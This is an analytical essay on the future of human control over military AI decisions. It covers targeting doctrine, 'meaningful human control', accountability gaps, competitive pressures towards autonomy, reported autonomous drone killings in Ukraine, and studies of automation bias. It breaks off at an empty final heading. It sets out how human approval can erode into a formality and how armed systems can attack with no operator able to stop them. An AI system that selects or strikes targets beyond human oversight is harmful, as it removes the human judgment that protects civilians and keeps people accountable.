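# The Future of Human Control over Military AI Decisions: Scenarios and Drivers of Change

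## What human control of military AI means today

Human control of military AI is a person's practical ability to understand, approve, change or stop a machine's part in a use of force. Discussion of it once focused mostly on future "killer robots", but now covers ordinary staff work because armed forces use AI to sort surveillance data, propose targets, match weapons to them, steer drones and advise commanders. The US military runs one such platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in all its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

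Governments that use military AI say that people remain responsible for the use of force. In September 2026, however, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues instead that targeting is still a command process and that commanders keep the authority over which risks to accept. These positions are closer than they look, because a commander can hold the authority to strike without being in a position to use it well.

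### One air strike, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone picks up a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. US forces would handle it through "dynamic targeting", the procedure for targets that turn up during the current day's operations. Targets known in advance go through a slower cycle, which takes 72 hours for daily air sorties, according to *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

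Finding the truck means noticing it among everything else the sensors record. Staff then decide whether the detection deserves a closer look, can wait for the slower cycle, or belongs on the no-strike list of protected people and places. AI already does a great deal at this stage. More than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Nobody can watch that many feeds unaided, so analysts increasingly start from what the software shows them.

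Analysts fix the target by pointing more sensors at the truck, confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough for a weapon. Image-recognition software can suggest the identification. The analysts also estimate how long the truck will stay vulnerable, which sets the deadline for the remaining steps. A person or program then tracks the truck, and if it is lost, the staff return to the fixing step.

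Most of the legal judgment happens in the fourth step, which is confusingly called "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A commander with the necessary authority then approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs warn that this process can take a long time, which is one reason armies want software for it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes three programs that the US military tested together in 2020. TITAN compiled sensor data, Prometheus recognised threats and generated their coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired each target with a weapon. A commander at the end of such a chain receives a target already matched to a weapon and has to decide how much of the software's work to re-examine.

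During the engagement, an aircraft crew receives the order and must understand it and keep checking that the target is still what the staff thought it was. A weapon with its own seeker may determine exactly what it hits. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second attack. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that if the data systems that informed the strike also supply the information about its effects, staff infer the outcome without observing it. They could then record a misidentified truck as a destroyed launcher.

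Some of this compression predates AI, which gave people a further reason to make their decisions earlier. Under the 2018 doctrine, an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps with much less coordination and approval, and the Joint Chiefs advise commanders to settle as much as possible in advance when targets are urgent. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), drawing on documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the company SoftwareSeni, interprets the change as turning the commander from the initiator of strikes into their monitor. The Pentagon has not released the text, so outsiders cannot check that interpretation, and it is hard to tell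 how far the new doctrine goes.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and nuclear command

The term "military AI" covers at least three arrangements, each with a different human role, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

| | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets once activated | Decides to activate it, and where and for how long |
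| Decision-support system | Finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions | Makes the formal decision |
| Nuclear command and control | Helps to process warning data and carry messages | Authorises or withholds nuclear weapons |

Autonomous weapons attract most of the attention. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters over an area, has been in service for years and is basically autonomous, according to the Hoover Institution, although its sensors cannot target people directly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

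Decision-support systems, such as Maven and Israel's Gospel, which recommends targets to human analysts, do far more of the daily work. Yet the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons, so it does not apply to any of the three programs from the 2020 test. According to a CNN report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, the wider law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the sequence from detection to attack.

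Nuclear command and control is a different case because it centers on a single decision that a head of government might face once, based on a warning that could be false. In 2024 the White House barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule from the launch order to the evidence behind it, a protection that conventional targeting mostly lacks.

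Treating these cases as one leads to bad arguments about remedies. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, and a promise about nuclear launch would not apply to drones. The cases do overlap somewhat. If an officer approves a decision-support system's recommendation without time to examine it, the result may differ little from an autonomous attack, though quite different rules apply.

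### What the loop labels leave out

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", or decision cycle. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it. A human out of the loop takes no part after activation. These terms are older than the weapons debate. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop them, finds them in a 1965 NASA review.

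It can be hard to say whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, because the answer depends on which task the loop covers. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is at once in the loop of driving the car and only on the loop of keeping a distance from the car ahead. The drone wingmen that the US Air Force is developing raise the same problem. A pilot gives an order and the drones carry it out. One could describe that pilot as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of it.

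The labels also set no minimum for how much judgment the operator must exercise. The US Army's C-RAM is a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, so the system formally has a human in the loop. A former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile, in a time span close to the limit of human reaction. This may be acceptable for mortar rounds in flight, which are easy to recognise and would otherwise land. The same approval would be a much weaker safeguard if the target were a person in a crowded street.

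What a label is worth depends on the time a person has, the information, the authority to refuse and the ability to stop what has begun. These can come apart. A vignette on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, puts an officer in front of a recommended strike at 02:47 with ninety seconds to decide. The legal adviser gets thirty of them. An allied country supplied the AI model. Allied analysts, none of whom the officer has met, spent sixteen hours building the picture of the target's movements, and the software reports a confidence of 0.94. The officer is in the loop by any definition and has full authority to say no, but has no time to look behind the number and little information about how the software arrived at it. (More time would not settle the matter either, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit that psychologists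 call automation bias.)

A person supervising a swarm of drones may have a good display and clear authority but no way to prevent the first wrong attack. She can only correct the swarm afterwards or call it back. DiNapoli accepts this as control over the system. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars and campaigners, goes further and asks for a means to suspend or abort an attack rapidly.

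### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known attempt to define the human role is the standard of "meaningful human control", which goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that works on the law of weapons. A British minister had just assured parliament that people would always control the country's weapons. But the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Article 36 answered that a human always sets some parameters of a machine's mission, so promising "human control" without defining it rules nothing out.

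The group set three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why anything in it has been proposed as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, because a single approval for a long series would leave no room to consider each target in its context. Article 36 (2015) later stated more bluntly that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

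States never agreed on a definition, and engineers could not build to a slogan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a theory. They borrowed from the philosophy of free will, in particular the idea that people control their actions when these flow from a capacity of their own that responds to reasons. Extended to machines, the idea yields two conditions:

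- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck and the commander would call off the strike for that reason, a weapon that tracks the commander's reasons holds its fire. A weapon that homes on engine heat does not, whoever pressed the button.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts their own moral part in it. An operator who has no idea how the system fails does not qualify.

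This account is stricter than Article 36's in one respect and looser in another. Under it, a strike that a human approved can still fail the standard if the human was a poor link between reasons and outcome. But it does not obviously require anyone to act at the moment of attack. A thoroughly tested defensive system could satisfy both conditions while running on its own, and the philosophers say that high autonomy and human control can go together. DiNapoli goes further. On his definition, control is meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes, whether as a designer or tester, an operator or a supervisor, and less control in one role requires more in another. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or none while a weapon is choosing its targets. Much of the disagreement over the standard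 is about whether it can. War regularly produces conditions that the testers did not think of, so testing cannot fully show how a system will behave.

The United States has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control as a standard in international talks. Its Directive 3000.09 instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the case, and the judgment can come early, for instance when someone decides to send a weapon into an area where only enemy tanks are present. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" but also refers to meaningful control through involvement that suits the context. Forty-two states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement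 in September 2025.

A contributor to The Cove considers the American, British and NATO wordings closely related because they all rest on the same humanitarian law, and DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies meaningful control, though in a disjointed form. These views have some merit, but the wordings place the burden of proof differently. An armed force that promises an "appropriate" level of judgment largely decides for itself what is appropriate. "Meaningful" is just as vague, but it gives outsiders grounds to object that a human approval was only a formality.

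### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or state to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Those who control a decision are often accountable for it, but not always. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and brought charges against the captain and a chief petty officer. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system years earlier is known to have faced consequences.

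The law of war holds both commanders and states responsible. Commanders answer for the attacks they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they also answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish. States answer for the acts of their armed forces and may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. Command responsibility fits AI imperfectly because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and software cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to look at the commander's decision to rely on the system and at what the commander knew of its faults.

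Some philosophers see a deeper problem. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, whose makers can no longer predict what they will do. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the idea to war crimes and considered who could be blamed. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so its choices are not straightforwardly theirs. Nobody can punish the machine. That leaves the officer who ordered its use. Sparrow grants that we can insist on holding the officer responsible, but only if we accept that officers will sometimes take all the blame for actions "over which they had no control". *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes this passage as the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons is unethical.

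Several replies deny that the responsibility gap exists or matters. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility over many people and can do the same for autonomous weapons. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If the area was full of men in blue hats, the fault lies with the commander and the intelligence staff who set the parameters. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with those who designed and tested it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, with a "blank check".

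These replies work well against the claim that nobody would have to answer, because commanders and states stay liable whatever the software did. They work less well against Sparrow's complaint about fairness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that some forms of legal liability need only a simple causal link to the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. A general who signs a blank check can resign or apologise, but it would be hard to convict her of a crime she could neither foresee nor prevent. Dividing blame fairly also requires evidence. After a plane crash, the Hoover Institution notes, investigators use the logs to separate the user's error from a technical one. Without similar records of what a targeting system recommended, and why, it may be impossible to distinguish the case of the crowded street from that of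 the misread hat. A state can therefore keep every formal line of accountability while actual human control weakens.

### Three scenarios

Drivers are factors that make one future more likely than another. They have conflicting effects on human control, and three scenarios make them easier to compare.

In the **continuity** scenario, AI systems improve and spread, but people still approve or supervise attacks with about as much time, information and authority as they have now, under national rules and existing humanitarian law.

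Under gradual erosion, the human role shrinks without anyone deciding to shrink it. Officers still sign for strikes and governments still promise human responsibility, but AI systems make more recommendations and officers have less time to review each one. Eventually, their approval has little effect on which strikes go ahead.

In a scenario of reform after a crisis, a disaster in which AI plays a visible part leads states to adopt binding limits. These might cover autonomous weapons, decision-support systems or nuclear command, depending on what went wrong and whom the public blames.

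The scenarios compare causes and are not forecasts. They can overlap; for example, a state might keep close human control over nuclear decisions while its air force spends less and less time on each target.

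## How competition for speed moves decisions to machines

An army that waits for a person to approve each attack may lose to one that does not. This is the main reason to expect human control to erode even where nobody wants it to. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that Ukraine needs to be "faster than the enemy in decision-making" and that its survival depends on AI, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

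Armies also move decisions to machines for reasons other than speed. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and armies are acquiring more machines than their personnel can steer.

### Reaction time

The case for automatic fire is strongest in defence, where the attacker determines how much time there is to respond. In an illustrative example with invented figures, a gun protects an outpost against attack drones. Radar detects a drone 2 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), which leaves the defenders 40 seconds before it arrives.

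| Step | Time taken | Time left | Distance of the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the drone | – | 40 s | 2,000 m |
| Software tracks and classifies it | 5 s | 35 s | 1,750 m |
| Operator examines the camera image | 10 s | 25 s | 1,250 m |
| Operator checks that it is not a friendly drone | 10 s | 15 s | 750 m |
| Officer approves | 5 s | 10 s | 500 m |
| Gun turns and fires a burst | 5 s | 5 s | 250 m |

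The human steps take 25 of the 35 seconds that pass before the first burst ends. If that burst misses, a second would end just as the drone arrives. Without the human steps, the gun finishes its first burst with 30 seconds left and has time for five more before the drone comes within 250 metres. If each burst has an even chance of hitting, the outpost stops the drone 50% of the time with human approval and more than 98% of the time without it. This overstates the automatic gun's advantage, because it fires its early bursts at long range, where guns are less accurate. A drone flying twice as fast would hit the outpost ten seconds before the officer was due to approve firing.

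A radar with a range of 4 kilometres would also gain time, adding 40 seconds, enough to keep every check and still fire several bursts. Or the officer could decide earlier, allowing automatic fire for a whole shift in a sector where no friendly aircraft will fly. She would then be on the loop, ready to switch the gun off. This is sensible if the sector really is free of friendly aircraft, because she can judge the sector carefully instead of rushing a judgment about each drone. But it depends on whether she can follow what the gun is doing. Peter Burt of the research group Drone Wars UK warns in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that operators may be unable to monitor or override a system if too many of its functions are automatic.

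Attackers are less often in such a hurry, but speed appeals to them because it lets them strike more targets. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI shortens the time between identifying and striking a target and lets forces attack an unprecedented number of targets each day (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). A commander who could safely spend ten minutes on one parked truck may spend thirty seconds on it because there are nineteen more on the list. The commander could relax that deadline, since the enemy did not impose it.

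### Jammed communications

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers by radio. A jammer floods those radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video and the drone stops receiving commands.

One remedy is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone that dozens of military units already use. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area, selects a target on a monitor and sees a red flash when the system has locked on. He then lets go of the control stick, and an onboard computer flies the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. In the test, the drone followed a moving car along a dirt road.

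Here the drone's pilot still chooses the target but may lose the ability to stop the attack. At 100 km/h, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a jammer has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the strike when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Technically, full autonomy is not far from this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that simple image-recognition tools let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. If jamming reaches further out, the pilot may lose the link before any target is in view. The army must then abandon the attack or let the software search for something to hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that in the second case humans make decisions only before launch, and that it may be impossible to verify afterwards what the drone saw or attacked.

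Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. The choice between cable and software depends partly on cost and range, so a state that cared enough about human control could pay for more of it.

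### One operator, many machines

Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that Ukraine is short of soldiers and that machines increasingly hold its front line. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with the account of a captured Russian who said he saw only drones until he surrendered. Russia also struggles to replace its losses, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

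A drone under manual control needs a pilot's attention for the whole flight. If software reduces this to ten seconds per minute, one person can handle six drones, and at one second per minute, sixty. Few public figures show how many drones an operator handles in practice, but Small Wars Journal describes a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, now under development, in which humans are necessary "only at the last step". One person who had to approve 64 interceptions within a minute would have less than a second for each.

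The ratio of operators to machines may not matter much for interceptors, which destroy other machines. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that interceptors with AI assistance have a success rate as high as 95%, and that interceptors account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills. The ratio would matter a great deal if an army used the same design against people on the ground. More operators would help, but a country buys these machines largely because it lacks people.

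### The rivalry as a two-player game

A simple game shows how these pressures can lead two states to an outcome neither wants. Each state chooses whether to keep or drop human approval. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops approval** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state A expects state B to keep human approval, A gets 3 points by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If A expects B to drop it, A gets 1 point by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop it and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better relations between the two states would not solve it, because even a state that fully trusted its rival to keep approval would gain by dropping its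 own.

Rival states might both keep human approval if they face the choice repeatedly. If each can see what the other does and would respond to a breach by dropping approval permanently, keeping it is the better choice as long as each state values every period at least half as much as the one before. But human approval can be a software setting, and a drone that requires it looks much like one that doesn't, so a state might not discover a breach for years.

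The first table also assumes that dropping approval works. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain why it might not in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. AI models are often brittle, meaning that their performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from their training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. If only one state drops approval, it might therefore hit its own troops, kill civilians or start a fight it did not want. Suppose such accidents reduce its payoff from 4 to 2.5.

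| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A drops approval** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to keep approval, A now does better by keeping it too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by dropping approval alone. It is also stable for both to drop approval, because a state that expects its rival to do so gets 2 from dropping it and 1 from keeping it. Which outcome they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B keeps approval. A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from keeping it and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from dropping it, so keeping approval is better when *p* is above two thirds.

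That is a lot of trust to expect between rivals, but states can reduce the amount needed. If better radar or fibre-optic drones raised the payoff of a state that kept human approval while its rival did not from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would fall to one half. Defences that work without full autonomy therefore make restraint easier, even if no treaty mentions them.

The remaining cell, in which both sides drop approval, may also be worse than it looks because it could lead to a "flash war", an escalation in which automated systems on two sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine that one might begin when an AI system patrolling a tense border mistakes warning shots for hostile fire and shoots back. If the other side has a similar system, both may have fired several times before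 a duty officer has read the first alert. Each system could pass all its tests and still contribute to this, because neither state can test its software against the other's. No publicly documented clash fits this description. But if states took the danger seriously enough to value the outcome in which both drop approval at less than 1, keeping approval would be the better choice in the second game whatever the rival did.

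But states act on what they believe the payoffs are, and there are reasons to expect them to err towards the first table. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. Their rivals' investments then seem to confirm the overestimate. Civilians and neutral countries are not players in this game, so harm to them counts only as far as one of the two governments cares about it. The model also fits peacetime rivals better than Russia and Ukraine, which are already fighting and have little reason to put *p* anywhere near two thirds.

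### Two reported killings in Ukraine

Two incidents in that war have shaped the debate about whether machines already kill without human approval. They differ in the quality of the evidence and the degree of autonomy involved.

The first took place near Bakhmut in 2024 and became public in June 2026, when the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to *New Scientist*. Ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions in a mode that AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* says was called "Terminator Mode". People chose the area and programmed the drones before launch, but had no video or other link to them afterwards. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators later flew other drones over the site and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck.

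If this is accurate, humans were fully out of the loop. But UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. Nobody could watch the attack, and the casualty count comes from inspecting an active front afterwards. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones and may benefit from a reputation for advanced ones. The claim that this was the first such killing is also uncertain, because a report by UN experts suggested that a Turkish-made drone had hunted fighters autonomously in Libya in 2020.

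In the second incident, on 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the drone's wreckage and other drones of the same type. The drones carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The stored data were unencrypted, and the experts said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack.

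Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But those photographs show modules from two other drones, and the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but they do not establish that software was choosing the target, because a drone can also fly to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images. The claim that software chose the target depends on Ukrainian specialists' description of code from an enemy weapon. Even so, the evidence is much better than it is for Bakhmut. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

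Human operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, though headlines called it fully autonomous. Its software was supposed to pick out the propane tanks on arrival, but before it got that far, the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded. The deaths are therefore weak evidence of how well the software could tell objects apart. A human pilot might have hit the same building, and people made the decision to attack a petrol station in a city. But the design removed any chance for someone watching the camera to see the civilians and turn the drone away. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim.

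### How common full autonomy is in late 2026

Partial autonomy is now routine in Ukraine, but the best public evidence suggests that full autonomy remains rare and mostly experimental. According to Meduza, until the Zaporizhzhia attack the two sides had used machine vision at scale only in the final stage, after an operator had chosen the target. The drone that NPR saw in October 2026 works this way. McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, wrote that September in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating at once within a few years.

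The Russian and Ukrainian armies are both testing more autonomous weapons. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous AI drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages, so it is unclear how Ukraine's tests fit with its rules.

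These estimates could be too low. Before the Bakhmut disclosure, Euromaidan Press reported, based on more than a dozen interviews, that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, a test had already taken place, and well-informed people either did not know or did not say. Outsiders also have difficulty classifying these weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's widely used Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets, as reportedly capable of autonomous targeting, but this does not show how often crews switch that capability on. Investigators needed the wreckage of the Molniya to draw any conclusion about it, and a drone that works properly leaves less wreckage.

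Ukrainian officials predict more autonomy soon. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. Tsvok expects a single AI network to oversee the battlefield, and a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). An earlier forecast gives some reason for caution. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, predicted that Ukraine must win the autonomy race no later than 2027, but at the end of 2026 pilots still choose most targets.

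### Why commanders might not want the fastest weapon

Commanders have reasons to doubt that a faster weapon is a better one, as the argument from competition assumes, above all because they need to know what a weapon will do. A drone that attacks everything it sees is usable only where there are no friendly troops, prisoners or civilians, which rules out much of most battlefields. Its owner also learns nothing from it. The Bakhmut test used ten drones to hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, and people had to send more aircraft to find that out. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. Security or the ministry's rules may be the reason, but the result would hardly have persuaded a commander to replace pilots.

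Ukraine's trials suggest that reliability matters to buyers. It tested more than 70 ground robots on criteria that included technical reliability, battlefield readiness, and performance under electronic warfare and at long range from the controller, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. The journal also reports the view that good targeting technology is useless without training. An army whose crews cannot use the equipment gains little from saving the few seconds that human approval takes.

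Those seconds often make no difference anyway. In the example of the outpost, human checks took up 25 of the 35 seconds before the end of the first burst. But if a drone needs ten minutes to reach a supply depot and an officer needs thirty seconds to approve the attack, dropping approval shortens the operation by less than 5%, and the depot will still be there. If ammunition is scarce, or the drone has to wait for the weather, the gain is even smaller. In such cases a state could keep human approval with almost no military disadvantage, whatever its rival did, and the first game's payoff of 4 for dropping it would be far too high.

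Where jamming is heavy, commanders' wish for reliable weapons can become a reason to adopt autonomy rather than resist it. If jammers stop eight out of ten piloted drones, a commander will regard an autonomous drone that hits its target four times in ten as more reliable, even if some of its misses kill the wrong people. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Commanders are therefore likely to keep human approval longest for attacks on fixed targets over working links, and to drop it first in air defence and in heavily jammed areas near the front.

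## How human approval can become a formality

An armed force can require human approval for every strike and still lose control of its strikes. The person who approves them may trust the software too much, have too little time, or no longer have the skill to judge a target without it. The software may also be that person's only source of information about the target. None of these problems requires a rule change, so they can arise even where commanders have no military reason to stop requiring approval.

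### Automation bias and its opposite

People who rely on automated advice can err by following it when it is wrong or by failing to act when it gives no warning. An officer who approves a strike because the software has mislabelled a clinic as a weapons store commits what psychologists call an error of commission. An officer who doesn't check whether a family has moved into a real weapons store, because the software raised no alert, commits an error of omission. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give several reasons for such errors in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Computer output looks objective, checking it takes effort, and a person who followed the machine can share the blame with it if the strike goes wrong.

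Better software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one carefully. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

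People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, each with 10 or 7 seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

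Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those with a perfect score (18%). Participants showed no general preference for machines, since they switched more often after advice from a well-trained human analyst than from a well-tested AI.

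These results measure how much the advice influenced participants, not how often it led them into error, because some of the advice was right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than chance, so taking a teammate's advice was often reasonable.

Kahn and colleagues therefore looked at wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, while the civilians had an 18% chance. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was human. This suggests training helps, though the civilians took the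 test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

The cadet study also reports a probably misleading figure for how often people rejected correct AI advice. It puts the rate at about 45% of trials in both groups, which would make aversion far more common than bias. But that rate is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and needed no change.

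### Why the experiments disagree

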